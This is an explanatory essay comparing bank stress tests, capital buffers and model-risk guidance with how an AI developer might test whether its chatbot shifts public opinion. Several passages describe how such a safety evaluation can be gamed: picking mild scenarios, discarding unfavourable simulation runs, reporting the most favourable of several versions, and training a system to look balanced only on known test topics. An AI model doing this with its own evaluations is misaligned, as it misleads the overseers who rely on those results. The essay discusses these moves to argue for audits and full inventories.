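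Testing the bank earlier would probably not have helped much, at least not through the scenario. In the 2022 and 2023 scenarios, as in 2026, short-term rates were near zero for most of the period and long-term rates fell too, so the bank's bonds would have gained value in the hypothetical recession. The tests also did little to assess whether depositors would leave. In 2019 the Federal Reserve had considered adding a rise in the cost of short-term wholesale funding, the money banks borrow from large investors. It postponed the change but admitted that reliance on funding prone to runs was "a key risk dimension" missing from the test.

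The bank's own calculations had shown interest-rate risk above its internal limits, according to the Federal Reserve's review of the failure, which Barr led. In 2022 managers changed, without good evidence, their assumption about how long deposits would stay, and the reported risk fell. A developer whose simulation gave a result of 5.5 points could lower it in much the same way, by assuming that people are slightly more resistant to changing their minds.

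The Fed's main scenario still leaves out a recession in which interest rates stay high. The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) argues that the scenario rules out such a recession because the Fed's calculations treat inflation as a result of strong demand. If a shortage, for example, pushed prices up instead, the central bank might keep rates high while unemployment rose. The criticism fits the Fed's published method, in which higher unemployment lowers inflation and so lowers rates. The 2026 market shock partly fills the gap, but only for the trading positions of eight banks. In 2024 the Fed also explored scenarios with rising rates and more expensive deposits, but the results did not affect any bank's capital requirement.

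A regulator cannot write a scenario for every risk. One commenter on the Fed's December 2017 proposal to revise its scenario rules suggested a war with North Korea, the collapse of the Bitcoin market or major losses from trader misconduct, but even a longer list would have gaps. The Fed's policy is to include risks of doubtful importance when the economy is booming, because real risks are hardest to see then.

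### Starting from failure

In a reverse stress test, the bank first defines failure, for example as the point where losses have used up its capital. It then works backward to find conditions that would cause failure, and asks whether they could plausibly occur. British regulators have required many firms to run these tests since 2010.

A hypothetical bank has $100 of bonds and $15 of capital. Its bonds lose roughly 6 percent of their value for each percentage point that interest rates rise, so a rise of 2.5 points would wipe out its capital. The bank's managers can see this danger without predicting interest rates. In 2021, they would only have needed to remember that the Fed's policy rate had been above 5 percent as recently as 2007.

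The method is useful because nobody can make the result look good by choosing a mild scenario. But it does not measure how likely the conditions are, and it can only find causes of failure that the quantitative model includes. A bank that calculates bond losses but ignores the risk that worried depositors will withdraw their money will find the wrong breaking point. The Fed has considered a related idea for its less severe scenarios, drawing on banks' "living wills", the plans in which they describe what could make them fail.

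### Climate scenarios

Supervisors have also had to write scenarios for events with no historical record. In 2021 the Bank of England asked the largest British banks and insurers to estimate their losses over 30 years under three climate scenarios: early government action, late and abrupt action, and no further action. Much of the damage from unchecked warming would come after those 30 years, so the Bank moved some of it into that period. The results, published in May 2022, suggested that annual profits would be around 10 to 15 percent lower on average. Firms' estimates differed widely, and the Bank did not use them to set capital requirements.

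The Federal Reserve ran a smaller pilot with the six largest US banks in 2023 and published a summary in May 2024. The banks estimated how their loans would perform after a severe hurricane in the Northeast and during a transition to a low-carbon economy. The summary focused on missing data and differences in method, and the pilot had no consequences for the banks' capital either. In January 2025, the Fed left the international network of central banks that designs climate scenarios, and that October it withdrew its climate risk principles for large banks.

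Because neither supervisor could copy a past crisis, both relied on climate science and economic reasoning about how damage or new policies would reach borrowers. They treated the results cautiously and did not pass or fail any firm.

### Bad conditions for the AI system

Suppose the AI system in the developer's example becomes far more popular than expected, and its share of people's attention, a, rises from 0.10 to 0.30. The formula then gives 0.40 / 0.65 = 0.615, so opinion shifts by 11.5 points, more than twice the limit.

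Moderate changes to two assumptions can have the same effect as a harsh value for one. If a rises only to 0.20 and people's susceptibility s rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the shift is again 11.5 points. With just one of these changes, it would be 8.3 or 6.5 points. A developer that varies its assumptions one at a time will therefore miss some of the worst outcomes.

For the reverse test, it helps to rearrange the formula so that it gives the shift directly:

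`shift = s·a·(1−x0) / (1 − s(1−a))`

Setting the shift to 0.05 and solving for one assumption at a time, with the others unchanged, gives these breaking points:

| Assumption | Developer's value | Value at which the shift reaches 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| AI system's share of attention (a) | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Susceptibility (s) | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Average starting opinion (x0) | 0.50 | 0.45 |

An AI system with 11 percent of people's attention instead of 10 would reach the limit. No experiment or usage survey is likely to measure attention that precisely.

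The starting opinion may be the most awkward of the three for the developer, because choosing a different topic is enough to change it, without any crisis. The developer simulated a topic on which the public was evenly split. On a topic where average opinion starts at 0.30, there are more people left to persuade, and the same AI system with the same share of attention moves opinion by 6.4 points, which exceeds the developer's own limit.

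### Who should write the scenario, and how severe it should be

In 2009 and 2011, the Fed let banks fill in parts of the market shock themselves, which made their results hard to compare. This is a good argument against leaving scenarios entirely to developers. A public body such as the AI Security Institute could write a common scenario for all developers, with fixed topics, a high share of attention and a persistent one-sided bias. Each developer should also add its own scenarios and run the reverse test, because it knows its product better than any outsider. However, a developer that knows the common scenario's topics in advance could train its AI system to be balanced only on those.

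Severity is harder to set, because the Fed can point to four severe recessions but there is no list of past occasions on which a chatbot swung a country's opinion. Usage data could provide a partial substitute. A scenario writer might assume that everyone comes to rely on the AI system as much as its heaviest users do today. Like the Fed's 10 percent floor for unemployment, this would apply a previously observed level to a calmer starting point.

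Research on another medium gives a rough check on the size of the result. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan estimated that the arrival of Fox News on local cable systems added 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points to the Republican vote share in the 2000 presidential election. A 5-point shift is at least seven times as large, so the developer's limit looks generous by comparison. But viewers cannot argue with a television channel, and Fox News was then only four years old, so the worst case for an AI system could be much larger.

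Because these anchors are so weak, the 11.5-point figure deserves about as much weight as the climate results. It is a reason to investigate but would be a poor basis for approving or blocking a release. The reverse test depends much less on anyone's idea of a severe scenario. To rely on the test's 4.5 points, the developer would have to show that its AI system's share of attention will stay below 11 percent, and it has no obvious way to show this.

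## How a scenario result becomes a capital requirement

To turn a scenario for the whole economy into a capital requirement for each bank, the Federal Reserve projects the bank's losses, income and capital over nine quarters. It then puts the worst point of the projection into a short formula, which gives the requirement as a percentage. Capital One is a useful example because its test results depend mostly on one kind of loan, credit card balances.

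### Capital One in the 2026 test

Holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets file FR Y-14 reports monthly, quarterly or yearly, depending on the report (Federal Register, 2026). The Federal Reserve enters this data and the scenario into quantitative models that it developed or selected itself (Federal Reserve, 2026). Capital One, for example, supplies the data on its loans, but the Federal Reserve's models estimate how many would default in the scenario.

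For a typical loan, the expected loss is the chance that the borrower defaults, times the amount owed at that point, times the share the bank fails to recover. If 20 percent of cardholders default, each owing $6,000, and the bank recovers a tenth of the debt, it loses an average of $1,080 per cardholder. Cardholders in financial trouble often borrow more before they stop paying, so the Fed includes that extra borrowing in the amount owed.

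In the Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2026), Capital One loses 21.8 percent of its card balances over the nine quarters. All the banks together lose 17.1 percent of their card balances and only 1.5 percent of their ordinary US mortgages. Capital One has to set aside $78.3 billion for bad loans. It also earns $64.8 billion after expenses, since card lenders charge high interest. After another $0.4 billion of smaller losses, it loses $13.9 billion in total before tax. Its capital ratio starts at 14.3 percent, falls as low as 11.0 percent and finishes at 11.2 percent.

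The Fed assumes that a bank's assets stay roughly the same size throughout the scenario, so a bank cannot improve its projected capital ratio by lending less. It also assumes that the bank pays no dividends on its common shares, which the buffer formula adds separately.

### Why the lowest point counts

As a group, the 32 banks in the 2026 test earn $719 billion after expenses, which covers their losses and leaves $1.2 billion. Their combined capital ratio still falls from 12.8 percent to a low of 11.2 percent in the fourth quarter before recovering to 12.7 percent, because most of the losses come early while the income arrives steadily. A supervisor who looked only at the end of the projection would see almost no effect from the recession.

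The Fed publishes quarterly capital ratios for the tested banks as a group, but only the starting, lowest and ending ratios for each bank. To show the full calculation, this example uses a hypothetical bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, so each $1 billion of capital equals one percentage point of its capital ratio. The example ignores tax.

| Quarter | Income after expenses ($bn) | Losses ($bn) | Capital ratio |
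|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 12.5% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 11.2% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 10.3% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 9.6% |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 9.3% |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 9.4% |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 9.6% |
| 7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 9.9% |
| 8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 10.3% |
| 9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 10.7% |

### The formula

The stress capital buffer is:

`buffer = the larger of 2.5% and (starting ratio − lowest ratio) + (four quarters of planned dividends ÷ risk-weighted assets)`

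The invented bank's ratio falls from 12.5 to 9.3 percent, a drop of 3.2 points. It plans to pay $0.5 billion in dividends over the year, which is 0.5 percent of its risk-weighted assets. Its buffer is the sum of the two, 3.7 percent. Adding the 4.5 percent minimum gives a required capital ratio of 8.2 percent. If the bank started a recession at that level, lost 3.2 points and paid its dividends, it would still have the minimum 4.5 percent.

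If the ratio had fallen by only 1.5 points, the sum would have been 2.0 percent and the 2.5 percent floor would have applied. In the Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026), 14 of the 33 companies have a buffer of 2.5 percent, two of them because they have never had one calculated from a test. Capital One's buffer is 4.5 percent, which brings its total requirement to 9 percent. Deutsche Bank's American company, DB USA, has the highest buffer, at 11.5 percent. The eight US banks that regulators consider most important to the global financial system must also meet a surcharge.

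After a bank receives a preliminary buffer figure, it can lower the buffer directly by reducing its planned dividends, according to the Federal Reserve's *Modifications to the Capital Plan Rule and Stress Capital Buffer Requirement*, a proposal from April 2025. The bank also has 15 days to ask the Fed to reconsider. Morgan Stanley made this request in 2025, and the Fed agreed to recalculate its buffer. According to its methodology for 2026, the Fed then made matching changes to two of the quantitative models in that year's test.

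If a bank's ratio falls into the buffer, the rules limit its dividends, share buybacks and bonuses. Regulators introduced such buffers after the 2007–09 crisis, when some banks kept paying dividends and bonuses while their finances deteriorated.

### Averaging two years

The September 2026 reform keeps this formula but changes how the fall in the ratio is calculated. From 2028, the Fed will use the average fall from the two latest tests, according to the Levy Economics Institute. 鲍 explains that the Fed is waiting until then so that both results come from quantitative models that the public has had a chance to comment on.

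Suppose the invented bank takes on more risk each year, and its dividends stay at 0.5 percent:

| Year | Fall in that year's test | Buffer from one test | Buffer from two-year average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 points | 2.5% | – |
| 2 | 3.2 points | 3.7% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 4.4 points | 4.9% | 4.3% |
| 4 | 4.4 points | 4.9% | 4.9% |

Averaging makes the rise more gradual, but in years 2 and 3 it leaves the bank with 0.6 points less capital than its latest test result would require. When risk is falling, the same lag makes the bank keep a larger buffer for longer.

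The Federal Reserve wants steadier requirements because a bank facing a sudden increase may have to sell shares at a low price or cut its lending. Using test results for 2019 to 2024, the Fed estimated that a two-year average would reduce year-to-year changes in the buffer by about 17 percent across all banks, and by 44 percent for the largest. A three-year average would have reduced them by about 40 percent across all banks, but the Fed thought the oldest results would be too stale, since a bank might have sold the tested loans two years earlier.

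Whether banks gain from averaging depends on when it starts. According to *DFAST averaging reform would hit 75% of tested banks*, an analysis on the financial news site Risk.net, 16 of the 22 banks tested in both 2025 and 2026 would have had a larger measured fall under averaging, because they did better in 2026 than in 2025. The Levy Economics Institute, by contrast, expects averaging to make requirements rise more slowly than the risk once the tests begin to capture the danger of persistently high interest rates.

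### The June 2026 results

The group's fall of 1.6 points in 2026 was the smallest since the Fed introduced the buffer in 2020, compared with 2.8 points in 2024. The Federal Reserve (2026) reported that loan losses grew, partly because the banks had expanded their lending by around 10 percent in 2025, but projected interest income grew too. The Fed's quantitative models carry a bank's strong recent income forward into the hypothetical recession, so a good year reduces the projected fall in the next test.

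Results varied widely between banks. Charles Schwab's ratio never fell below its starting point; Schwab is a broker with few risky loans. First Citizens, which bought much of the failed Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, came closest to the minimum, with its ratio falling from 11.2 to 6.7 percent.

None of this changed any bank's buffer, because the Board had frozen buffers until 2027. The freeze helped First Citizens, which lost 4.5 points in the test. The formula would have given it a buffer of at least 4.5 percent, but it keeps the 2.5 percent that applies to newcomers. The freeze probably hurt Capital One, whose fall of 3.3 points would have produced a buffer below its current 4.5 percent unless it planned dividends of about 1.2 percent of its risk-weighted assets or more. According to 鲍, large banks paid record amounts to shareholders after the results came out.

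### The test of 2009

The first American stress test was meant to find out urgently how much capital the big banks were missing and to persuade distrustful investors that the answer was right. Supervisors gave the 19 banks a "more adverse" scenario in which the recession was deeper and longer than forecasters expected, with a further severe fall in house prices. Each bank estimated its own losses for 2009 and 2010, and supervisors reviewed the data, questioned the assumptions and adjusted the results.

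The scenario assumed that unemployment would average 8.9 percent in 2009, but it averaged 9.3 percent. Many commentators at the time doubted that the test was harsh enough to be credible.

On 7 May 2009 supervisors published each bank's results. Bank of America accounted for $33.9 billion of the $75 billion shortfall. The ten institutions that fell short had six months to raise the missing capital. Barr notes that nine of them raised it privately. The other, the car lender GMAC, now called Ally, turned to the Treasury.

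The Treasury's money was important even to the banks that did not need more of it. Congress had set up a rescue fund, the Troubled Asset Relief Program, and 18 of the 19 institutions had already taken just under $190 billion from it. Any bank that failed to find private investors could get more from the fund. Supervisors could therefore publish bad results for a bank without causing it to fail, and investors could buy its shares knowing that it would get the capital it needed. Barr, who helped run the rescue, thinks this backstop played a big role in the test's success.

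After the results, bank shares recovered and the cost of insuring against a large bank's default returned to its level before the worst of the crisis, though lending took longer to recover. But shares had already begun to rise in March, and the government was also guaranteeing bank debt and supporting markets, so nobody can say how much of the recovery came from the test. The economists Stavros Peristiani, Donald Morgan and Vanessa Savino of the New York Fed found in 2010 that investors had largely worked out for themselves which banks would fall short, but learned the size of each shortfall from the results. Shares in banks with unexpectedly large shortfalls did worse.

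In July 2010 European supervisors tested 91 banks and found a total capital shortfall of only €3.5 billion. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but by the end of November the Irish government was negotiating an international rescue, largely because of its banks. European supervisors had a reason to avoid a tougher test, because Europe had no common fund to cover the larger shortfall it might have revealed.

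### What a test of one bank leaves out

The Fed assumes each bank keeps its assets while the scenario unfolds. In a real crisis, banks sell assets, and one bank's sales can hurt another.

Two hypothetical banks each have $100 of assets, including $50 of the same bonds, and $10 of capital. Each wants to keep its capital at a tenth of its assets. The first bank loses $2 on loans, which leaves it with $98 of assets and $8 of capital, so it sells $18 of bonds to reduce its assets to $80. If those sales push the bond price down by 2 percent, the second bank loses $1 even though it made no bad loans. It then has to sell $9 of assets to get back to its target, and if it sells bonds, the price falls again. Economists call this a fire sale. Losses can also spread when a failing bank cannot repay what it borrowed from other banks, or when frightened depositors withdraw money from healthy ones.

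The Bank of England tried to study such effects in its first system-wide exploratory scenario, which it completed in November 2024 and did not use to set capital requirements. About 50 banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds and other firms described how they would respond to a sudden market shock. The Bank added up their answers, worked out how those actions would affect markets, and asked again. Some of the plans were incompatible. Funds that needed cash expected to borrow it from banks, but the banks did not intend to lend as much as the funds needed. So many firms planned to sell sterling corporate bonds that there would have been too few buyers. Testing any one firm would have missed this because each plan looked reasonable by itself.

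Researchers also build agent-based simulations of the financial system, in which each bank or fund follows rules like those of the two invented banks. In a 2020 Bank of England working paper, Doyne Farmer, Alissa Kleinnijenhuis and colleagues simulated the European financial system this way. They found that the system could be stable or unstable for the same results in tests of individual banks, depending on how strongly it amplified shocks. A supervisor who ignores interactions between institutions could therefore badly underestimate the buffers banks need. As with simulated voters, the results depend on behavioral rules, which are hard to check before a crisis.

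A social simulation includes one kind of contagion, because its people influence one another, but it may leave out other companies' AI systems. Suppose two developers release systems biased in the same direction, and each system gets a tenth of everyone's attention. Each developer simulates only its own product, finds a shift of 4.5 points and reports that it is under the 5-point limit. With both on the market, the combined share of attention is 0.20 and the formula gives a shift of 8.3 points. Opposite biases would partly cancel out, but companies that train on similar data may well end up with similar biases. No single developer can test the combined effect properly, because it would need to know its competitors' biases and usage.

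### What could do the job of capital

A bank that falls short can keep its profits, cut its dividends, sell shares or reduce its risky assets. The capital then absorbs losses from any cause, including causes the scenario left out. An AI developer whose simulated shift is too large needs both a way to respond to the result and some protection if the result is wrong.

**A margin below the limit** is the closest equivalent to the buffer. Suppose the AI system's share of attention triples in the severe scenario. To keep the shift under 5 points, the share must stay below about 11 percent in that scenario, and so below 3.7 percent in normal times. The formula gives a shift of 1.8 points at 3.7 percent, so the developer would have to use 1.8 points as its working limit, which leaves a margin of 3.2 points. Its result of 4.5 points would be far too high.

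Such a margin would be worth having, but it is less certain than a bank's capital, because accountants can mostly count capital without knowing how bad the next recession will be. The developer's margin is the difference between a limit and a simulation's estimate. If the simulation is wrong about how easily people change their minds, the developer may have had no margin at all.

Of the formula's three inputs, a developer controls only the share of attention, which it can adjust with a usage cap much as a bank can adjust its dividends. It could limit how much time each person spends with the system, or restrict conversations on topics that will soon be put to a vote. Either measure would reduce revenue, and some users would move to another company's product, which may lean the same way.

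**A staged release** would let the developer compare the simulation with reality while few people use the system. But small exposures have small effects. If the system has 1 percent of everyone's attention, the formula gives a shift of half a point. A survey comparing people with and without access would need more than 50,000 people in each group to detect that shift reliably, assuming a typical spread of opinion (a standard deviation of 0.3 on the formula's scale). A staged release could catch an effect many times larger than the simulation predicted, but could hardly confirm that the true shift will stay below 5 points at full scale.

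A duty to withdraw the AI system looks effective in the formula. Once the system is gone, people drift back toward their starting opinions. At a susceptibility of 0.5, the shift halves every round, so only 0.6 of the 4.5 points remain after three rounds. At a susceptibility of 0.9, however, only a tenth of the remaining shift fades each round, and the formula doesn't specify whether a round lasts a day or a year. Real effects can also last. In a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello and colleagues, conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 percent on average, and the reduction had not faded two months later. Withdrawal also requires someone to notice the problem first, and it comes too late if the vote has already taken place.

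A margin and a cap could reasonably fill the first role, by turning a simulation result into a requirement for the developer. None of the four measures fills the second role, replacing what was lost. Bank capital can do this because any dollar can replace a lost one, but nobody can hold a reserve of unchanged opinions to replace those that changed. A court can annul an election, as Romania's constitutional court did in December 2024 over alleged covert online campaigning, but that remedy is drastic and bitterly disputed.

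The missing backstop also affects how honestly the test is likely to be run. American supervisors in 2009 could risk finding a $75 billion shortfall because there was money to fill it. A developer whose simulation shows a shift of 11.5 points has little choice except to delay or restrict its product at its own expense, so it has much the same reason as the European supervisors of 2010 to choose a test that finds very little.

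## Which quantitative models are governed and how they are listed

A developer that wants to report a small shift can choose a mild scenario, or it can run several simulations and publish only the most favorable one. To catch selective publication, an outsider would need a list of every simulation the developer had run. Large banks keep a similar firm-wide list of their quantitative models, called a model inventory. From 2011 to 2026, the guidance known as SR 11-7 described what it should contain.

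### What SR 11-7 counted as a quantitative model

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7, in 2011. It defined a quantitative model broadly, as any method, system or approach that uses "statistical, economic, financial, or mathematical theories, techniques, and assumptions" to turn input data into quantitative estimates.

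The definition has three components: inputs, processing and reporting. In the running example, the inputs are people's susceptibility, the AI system's share of attention and the starting opinion. The processing component is the Friedkin–Johnsen formula. The reporting component is the sentence in which the developer tells its managers that the shift is 4.5 points and the limit is 5. That sentence can mislead them even if the arithmetic is right, for instance if it omits that the developer simulated only one topic.

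The guidance covered models whose inputs were partly or wholly expert judgment, provided that the output was a number. A bank therefore couldn't avoid the guidance by having its staff estimate the inputs.

### Error and misuse

A quantitative model can do harm because it contains an error or because people misuse it. Errors can enter at any stage, from the choice of theory to the computer code. For example, if the developer typed 0.01 instead of 0.10 for the AI system's share of attention, the formula would give a falsely reassuring shift of half a point.

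A quantitative model can be misused even when its calculations are correct. For example, the 4.5 points apply only to an evenly split topic, so citing them for another kind of topic would be misuse. The Federal Reserve and OCC warned that banks may misuse a quantitative model deliberately, by applying it to a new product, or without noticing, as markets and customers change. A chatbot's users change too, so a simulation that was adequate at release could be badly out of date a year later.

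### When several quantitative models share a flaw

Supervisors also wanted banks to consider model risk in the aggregate, because models can fail together. One model may use another's output, or several may depend on the same data and assumptions.

Suppose a developer uses both the formula and a population simulated by language models, and each method has a one in ten chance of badly underestimating the true shift. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong only one time in a hundred, so their agreement is reassuring. But if both use the same experiment to estimate how easily people change their minds, and that experiment is the most likely source of error, they will be wrong together nearly one time in ten, and their agreement adds very little.

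The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* partly blames the losses of 2008 on quantitative models that underestimated how strongly risks move together in a crisis. It raises a similar worry about several AI agents working on one business process, where each agent's output becomes the next one's input and a single mistake can spread through the whole process.

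Many companies can also share the same flaw. If every AI developer rented the same language model to play its simulated voters, one defect in that model could lower all their estimates. A regulator that collected every developer's inventory could see that they all relied on the same model, which no developer could tell from its own inventory.

### The replacement of April 2026

SR 26-2 narrows the definition. A quantitative model must now be "complex", and the definition no longer lists mathematical theories among those a model may apply. It excludes simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet calculation, and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it.

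If a bank ran the developer's simulation, the new guidance, SR 26-2, might not cover either version of it. The version that uses the Friedkin–Johnsen formula is little more than simple arithmetic, and the theory behind it comes from sociology. The version in which language models play the population is complex, but it is generative AI, which SR 26-2 excludes. The 2011 definition would have covered both versions.

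The definition of model risk also changed. In 2011 it meant the potential for "adverse consequences", including damage to a bank's reputation. The Federal Reserve now defines it as the potential for adverse financial consequences. That may suit a bank, but an AI developer that copied the new wording would leave out the harm it is trying to assess, because a shift in public opinion need not cost the developer money.

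The new guidance, SR 26-2, is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it can be relevant to smaller ones that use many complex quantitative models. It also has less force than SR 11-7. SR 11-7 was not a law either, but it told all banks to make sure their policies were consistent with it, and it was the industry's standard for 15 years, according to the American Banker piece. A bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for ignoring SR 26-2, but supervisors can still act if poor model risk management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices.

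The same opinion piece reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found SR 11-7 to be a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. The Act requires agencies to send their rules to Congress, which can overturn them. The finding does not by itself make SR 11-7 legally binding, because the Act's broad definition of a rule includes much guidance that nobody has a legal duty to follow.

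### How much attention each one deserves

A large bank cannot examine every quantitative model with the same care. SR 26-2 gives it a way to set priorities, starting with **inherent risk**, which depends on how a quantitative model is built. Inherent risk rises with more complexity, more critical assumptions, poorer inputs and gaps in the data.

A quantitative model's **exposure** and **purpose** together determine its **materiality**. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's decisions, which the bank can often measure, for example by the size of the loan portfolio concerned. Purpose is a matter of judgment, and models that help meet regulatory requirements or control financial risk generally rank higher than others. If a bank considers a model immaterial, it may do no more than identify it, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material.

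The developer's formula is very simple, which lowers its inherent risk, but the result depends heavily on a susceptibility and an attention share that the developer only assumed. The same formula that is immaterial as an illustration in a researcher's paper becomes highly material once managers rely on it to release a chatbot to 100 million people.

The scheme is sensible, but each bank applies it to its own models. The people who use a quantitative model have a reason to call it immaterial, because doing so saves work.

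### AI outside the guidance

A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI on the grounds that they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other kinds of AI, such as a conventional machine-learning system that scores loan applications, are still covered. Banks have to use their general risk management to work out suitable controls for the excluded kinds.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the change, said the agencies planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". More than seven months later, they do not appear to have published it. But by June examiners had begun asking banks about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026) notes that federal banking agencies spent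 the year putting agentic AI outside their guidance, while a group of attorneys general wanted Congress to do the opposite.

On 4 November the OCC partly filled the gap with a framework for its own examiners, announced in its bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is essentially the agency's new name for AI, following an executive order. The OCC suggests that a bank could rate each use of AI by the consequences of failure, the AI's freedom to act and the amount of human oversight, rather than by the AI's technical sophistication. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced one that only helps staff draft documents.

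This would be a better starting point for AI developers than the April definition, because even a crude formula would get close scrutiny if a release depended on it. But the framework is no stricter than SR 26-2. It creates no new expectations for banks, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

### Britain and Canada

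Other countries have kept AI inside their rules on model risk. The Bank of England's supervisory statement SS1/23 has applied since May 2024 to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with internal models. Its definition of a model is wider than the American ones because the output need not be a number. The statement does not exclude AI, and banks can consider how hard a quantitative model is to explain when they rate its complexity.

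Canada's banking and insurance supervisor published the final version of its guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect in May 2027. The guideline explicitly includes AI and machine learning and applies to insurers as well as banks.

| | SR 11-7 (US, 2011) | SR 26-2 (US, 2026) | SS1/23 (Britain) | E-23 (Canada) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Banks of all sizes | Banks above $30 billion | Banks with approved internal models | Federally regulated banks and insurers |
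| Generative AI | Not mentioned | Excluded | Not excluded | Included |
| Status | Replaced in April 2026 | In force, not enforceable | In force since May 2024 | Takes effect in May 2027 |

A British bank that used language models to simulate its customers for an important decision would probably have to treat the simulation as a quantitative model. An American bank could run the same simulation without being covered by the model risk guidance.

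### What a model inventory contains

SR 11-7 required someone at each bank to maintain a firm-wide list of quantitative models in use, under development or recently retired, though each part of the bank could also keep its own list. A variation of a model that needed its own validation, a check of whether it worked as expected, got a separate entry with a cross-reference to the model's other variations.

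Each entry began with the quantitative model's purpose and the products it was designed for, followed by its actual or expected use and any restrictions. A reader could compare these fields to see whether the bank had started using the model for something its builders never intended.

The entry then listed the type and source of the inputs and the underlying components, which could include other quantitative models. A bank needs this information to find flaws that several models share. If a set of house price forecasts turns out to be wrong, the bank can look up every calculation that used it. The entry next listed the outputs and their intended use.

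Other fields recorded whether the model was working properly, when it was last updated, and any exceptions to the bank's own policies, such as permission to use the model before validation was complete. The entry also named the individuals responsible for development and validation. Names are useful because a committee can easily lose track of a problem that everyone assumes someone else is handling.

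Finally, the entry gave the dates of completed and planned validation work and the period for which the bank expected the quantitative model to remain valid. To fill in that last field, the bank had to decide in advance when a result would be too old to trust.

SR 26-2 keeps the inventory but drops the list of fields. The Federal Reserve now describes an inventory as common industry practice and asks only for enough information to understand the risks, individually and in the aggregate. SR 26-2 no longer mentions recently retired quantitative models. A bank can probably omit them without losing much, but they may be the most revealing entries in an AI developer's inventory, since a simulation that produced an unwelcome result is likely to be among them.

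### Quantitative models bought from someone else

Banks buy many of their quantitative models, and the seller may keep the code and data secret. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC told banks to ask the seller for test results, a clear statement of the product's limitations and evidence of how it was developed. The bank also had to validate its own use of the product. Without the code, it could still vary the inputs to see how the output changed, compare the output with that of other methods, and check the forecasts against its own experience. It also needed a plan in case the seller withdrew the product or went out of business.

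The principles in the 2026 guidance apply to purchased models even if the buyer does not receive the code, data or methodology. Five months after that guidance, the agencies proposed new guidance on relying on outside companies more generally (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026).

An AI developer that rents another company's language model to simulate a population is in the buyer's position. It usually cannot inspect the training data, so it may not know whether they describe the experiments used to check the language model. The owner may also update or retire the language model, after which nobody outside that company can repeat the simulation. A developer can avoid this by using a language model with downloadable weights and keeping a copy.

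If the developer uses its own language model instead, it has full access, but an outside reviewer, like the buyer, has to rely on what the developer provides.

### An entry for the running example

Suppose the developer backs up its formula with 1,000 agents played by a language model and again gets a shift of 4.5 points. Its inventory entry might look like this, with invented details. Banks list quantitative models but not each run, so the row on runs is an addition.

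| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose when built | Compare two versions of the AI system for a research paper |
| Actual use | Evidence in the safety case for release |
| Restrictions | One evenly split topic; no competing AI systems |
| Inputs | Demographic profiles from a public survey; attention share of 10%, assumed by the team |
| Components | The developer's own language model, which plays all the agents |
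| Output | Shift of 4.5 points, for comparison with a limit of 5 |
| Runs | 40 with-and-without pairs; 10 discarded because agents fell out of character |
| Other versions | Four, all retired, with different wording in the profiles |
| Condition | Working; last updated August 2026 |
| Exceptions to policy | In use before validation is complete |
| People responsible | One named researcher; a named colleague on the same team for validation |
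| Validation | Compared with one survey experiment in March 2026; no further check planned |
| Valid until | February 2027, or any change to the AI system or the language model |

The first two rows show that a research tool is now used as evidence for a release. If the agents change their minds only half as readily as real people, the simulation may still correctly identify the more persuasive version, but its estimated shift of 4.5 points would be half the true shift of 9. Under SR 26-2, it is sound practice to consider further analysis and review the existing controls when extending a quantitative model to a new use. The entry gives no sign that the developer has done either.

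The choice of language model is a more serious problem. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's method for training language models to be harder to persuade cut the average opinion shift by about half or more. A developer might train its models this way to protect them from manipulation. If it then used one of them to simulate the population, a simulated shift of 9 points could fall below the limit of 5 even though real people were no harder to persuade.

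The agents may also share the AI system's political leaning, because the same company trained both. If they start at an average opinion of 0.60 instead of 0.50, they have less room to move, and the formula gives a shift of only 3.6 points. Running the agents on another company's language model would reduce both problems, though its training data might have given it a similar leaning.

The developer should have written its rule for discarding runs before it saw any results. Its reason for discarding ten runs is plausible, since an agent that forgets which person it is playing provides little evidence about voters. But agents might well fall out of character most often when the AI system is pressing them hardest, so discarding those runs could lower the average shift. If the average was 4.5 points in the 30 runs the developer kept and 7.5 in the ten it discarded, the average across all 40 would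 be 5.25 points, which is over the limit.

The four retired versions raise a similar question. Suppose the true shift is 5.5 points and five equally reasonable versions give results that scatter around it with a standard deviation of 1 point. The lowest of the five will average about 4.3 points. A developer that tries all five and reports the lowest can therefore expect to pass its own test without altering any figures. Reviewers who had all five results could see the spread and ask why the developer chose the version it reported.

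The developer compared the simulation with real people in March but updated it in August, so nobody has checked the current version against real people.

This depends on the developer listing everything. The Federal Reserve and OCC expected banks' internal auditors to check that the inventory was accurate and complete. Running a simulation with a thousand agents leaves records in the AI developer's computing logs of when the language model was used and for how long. The developer could give an outside auditor access to these logs, and the auditor could then look for simulations missing from the inventory.

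## Effective challenge: who may question a quantitative model and stop its use

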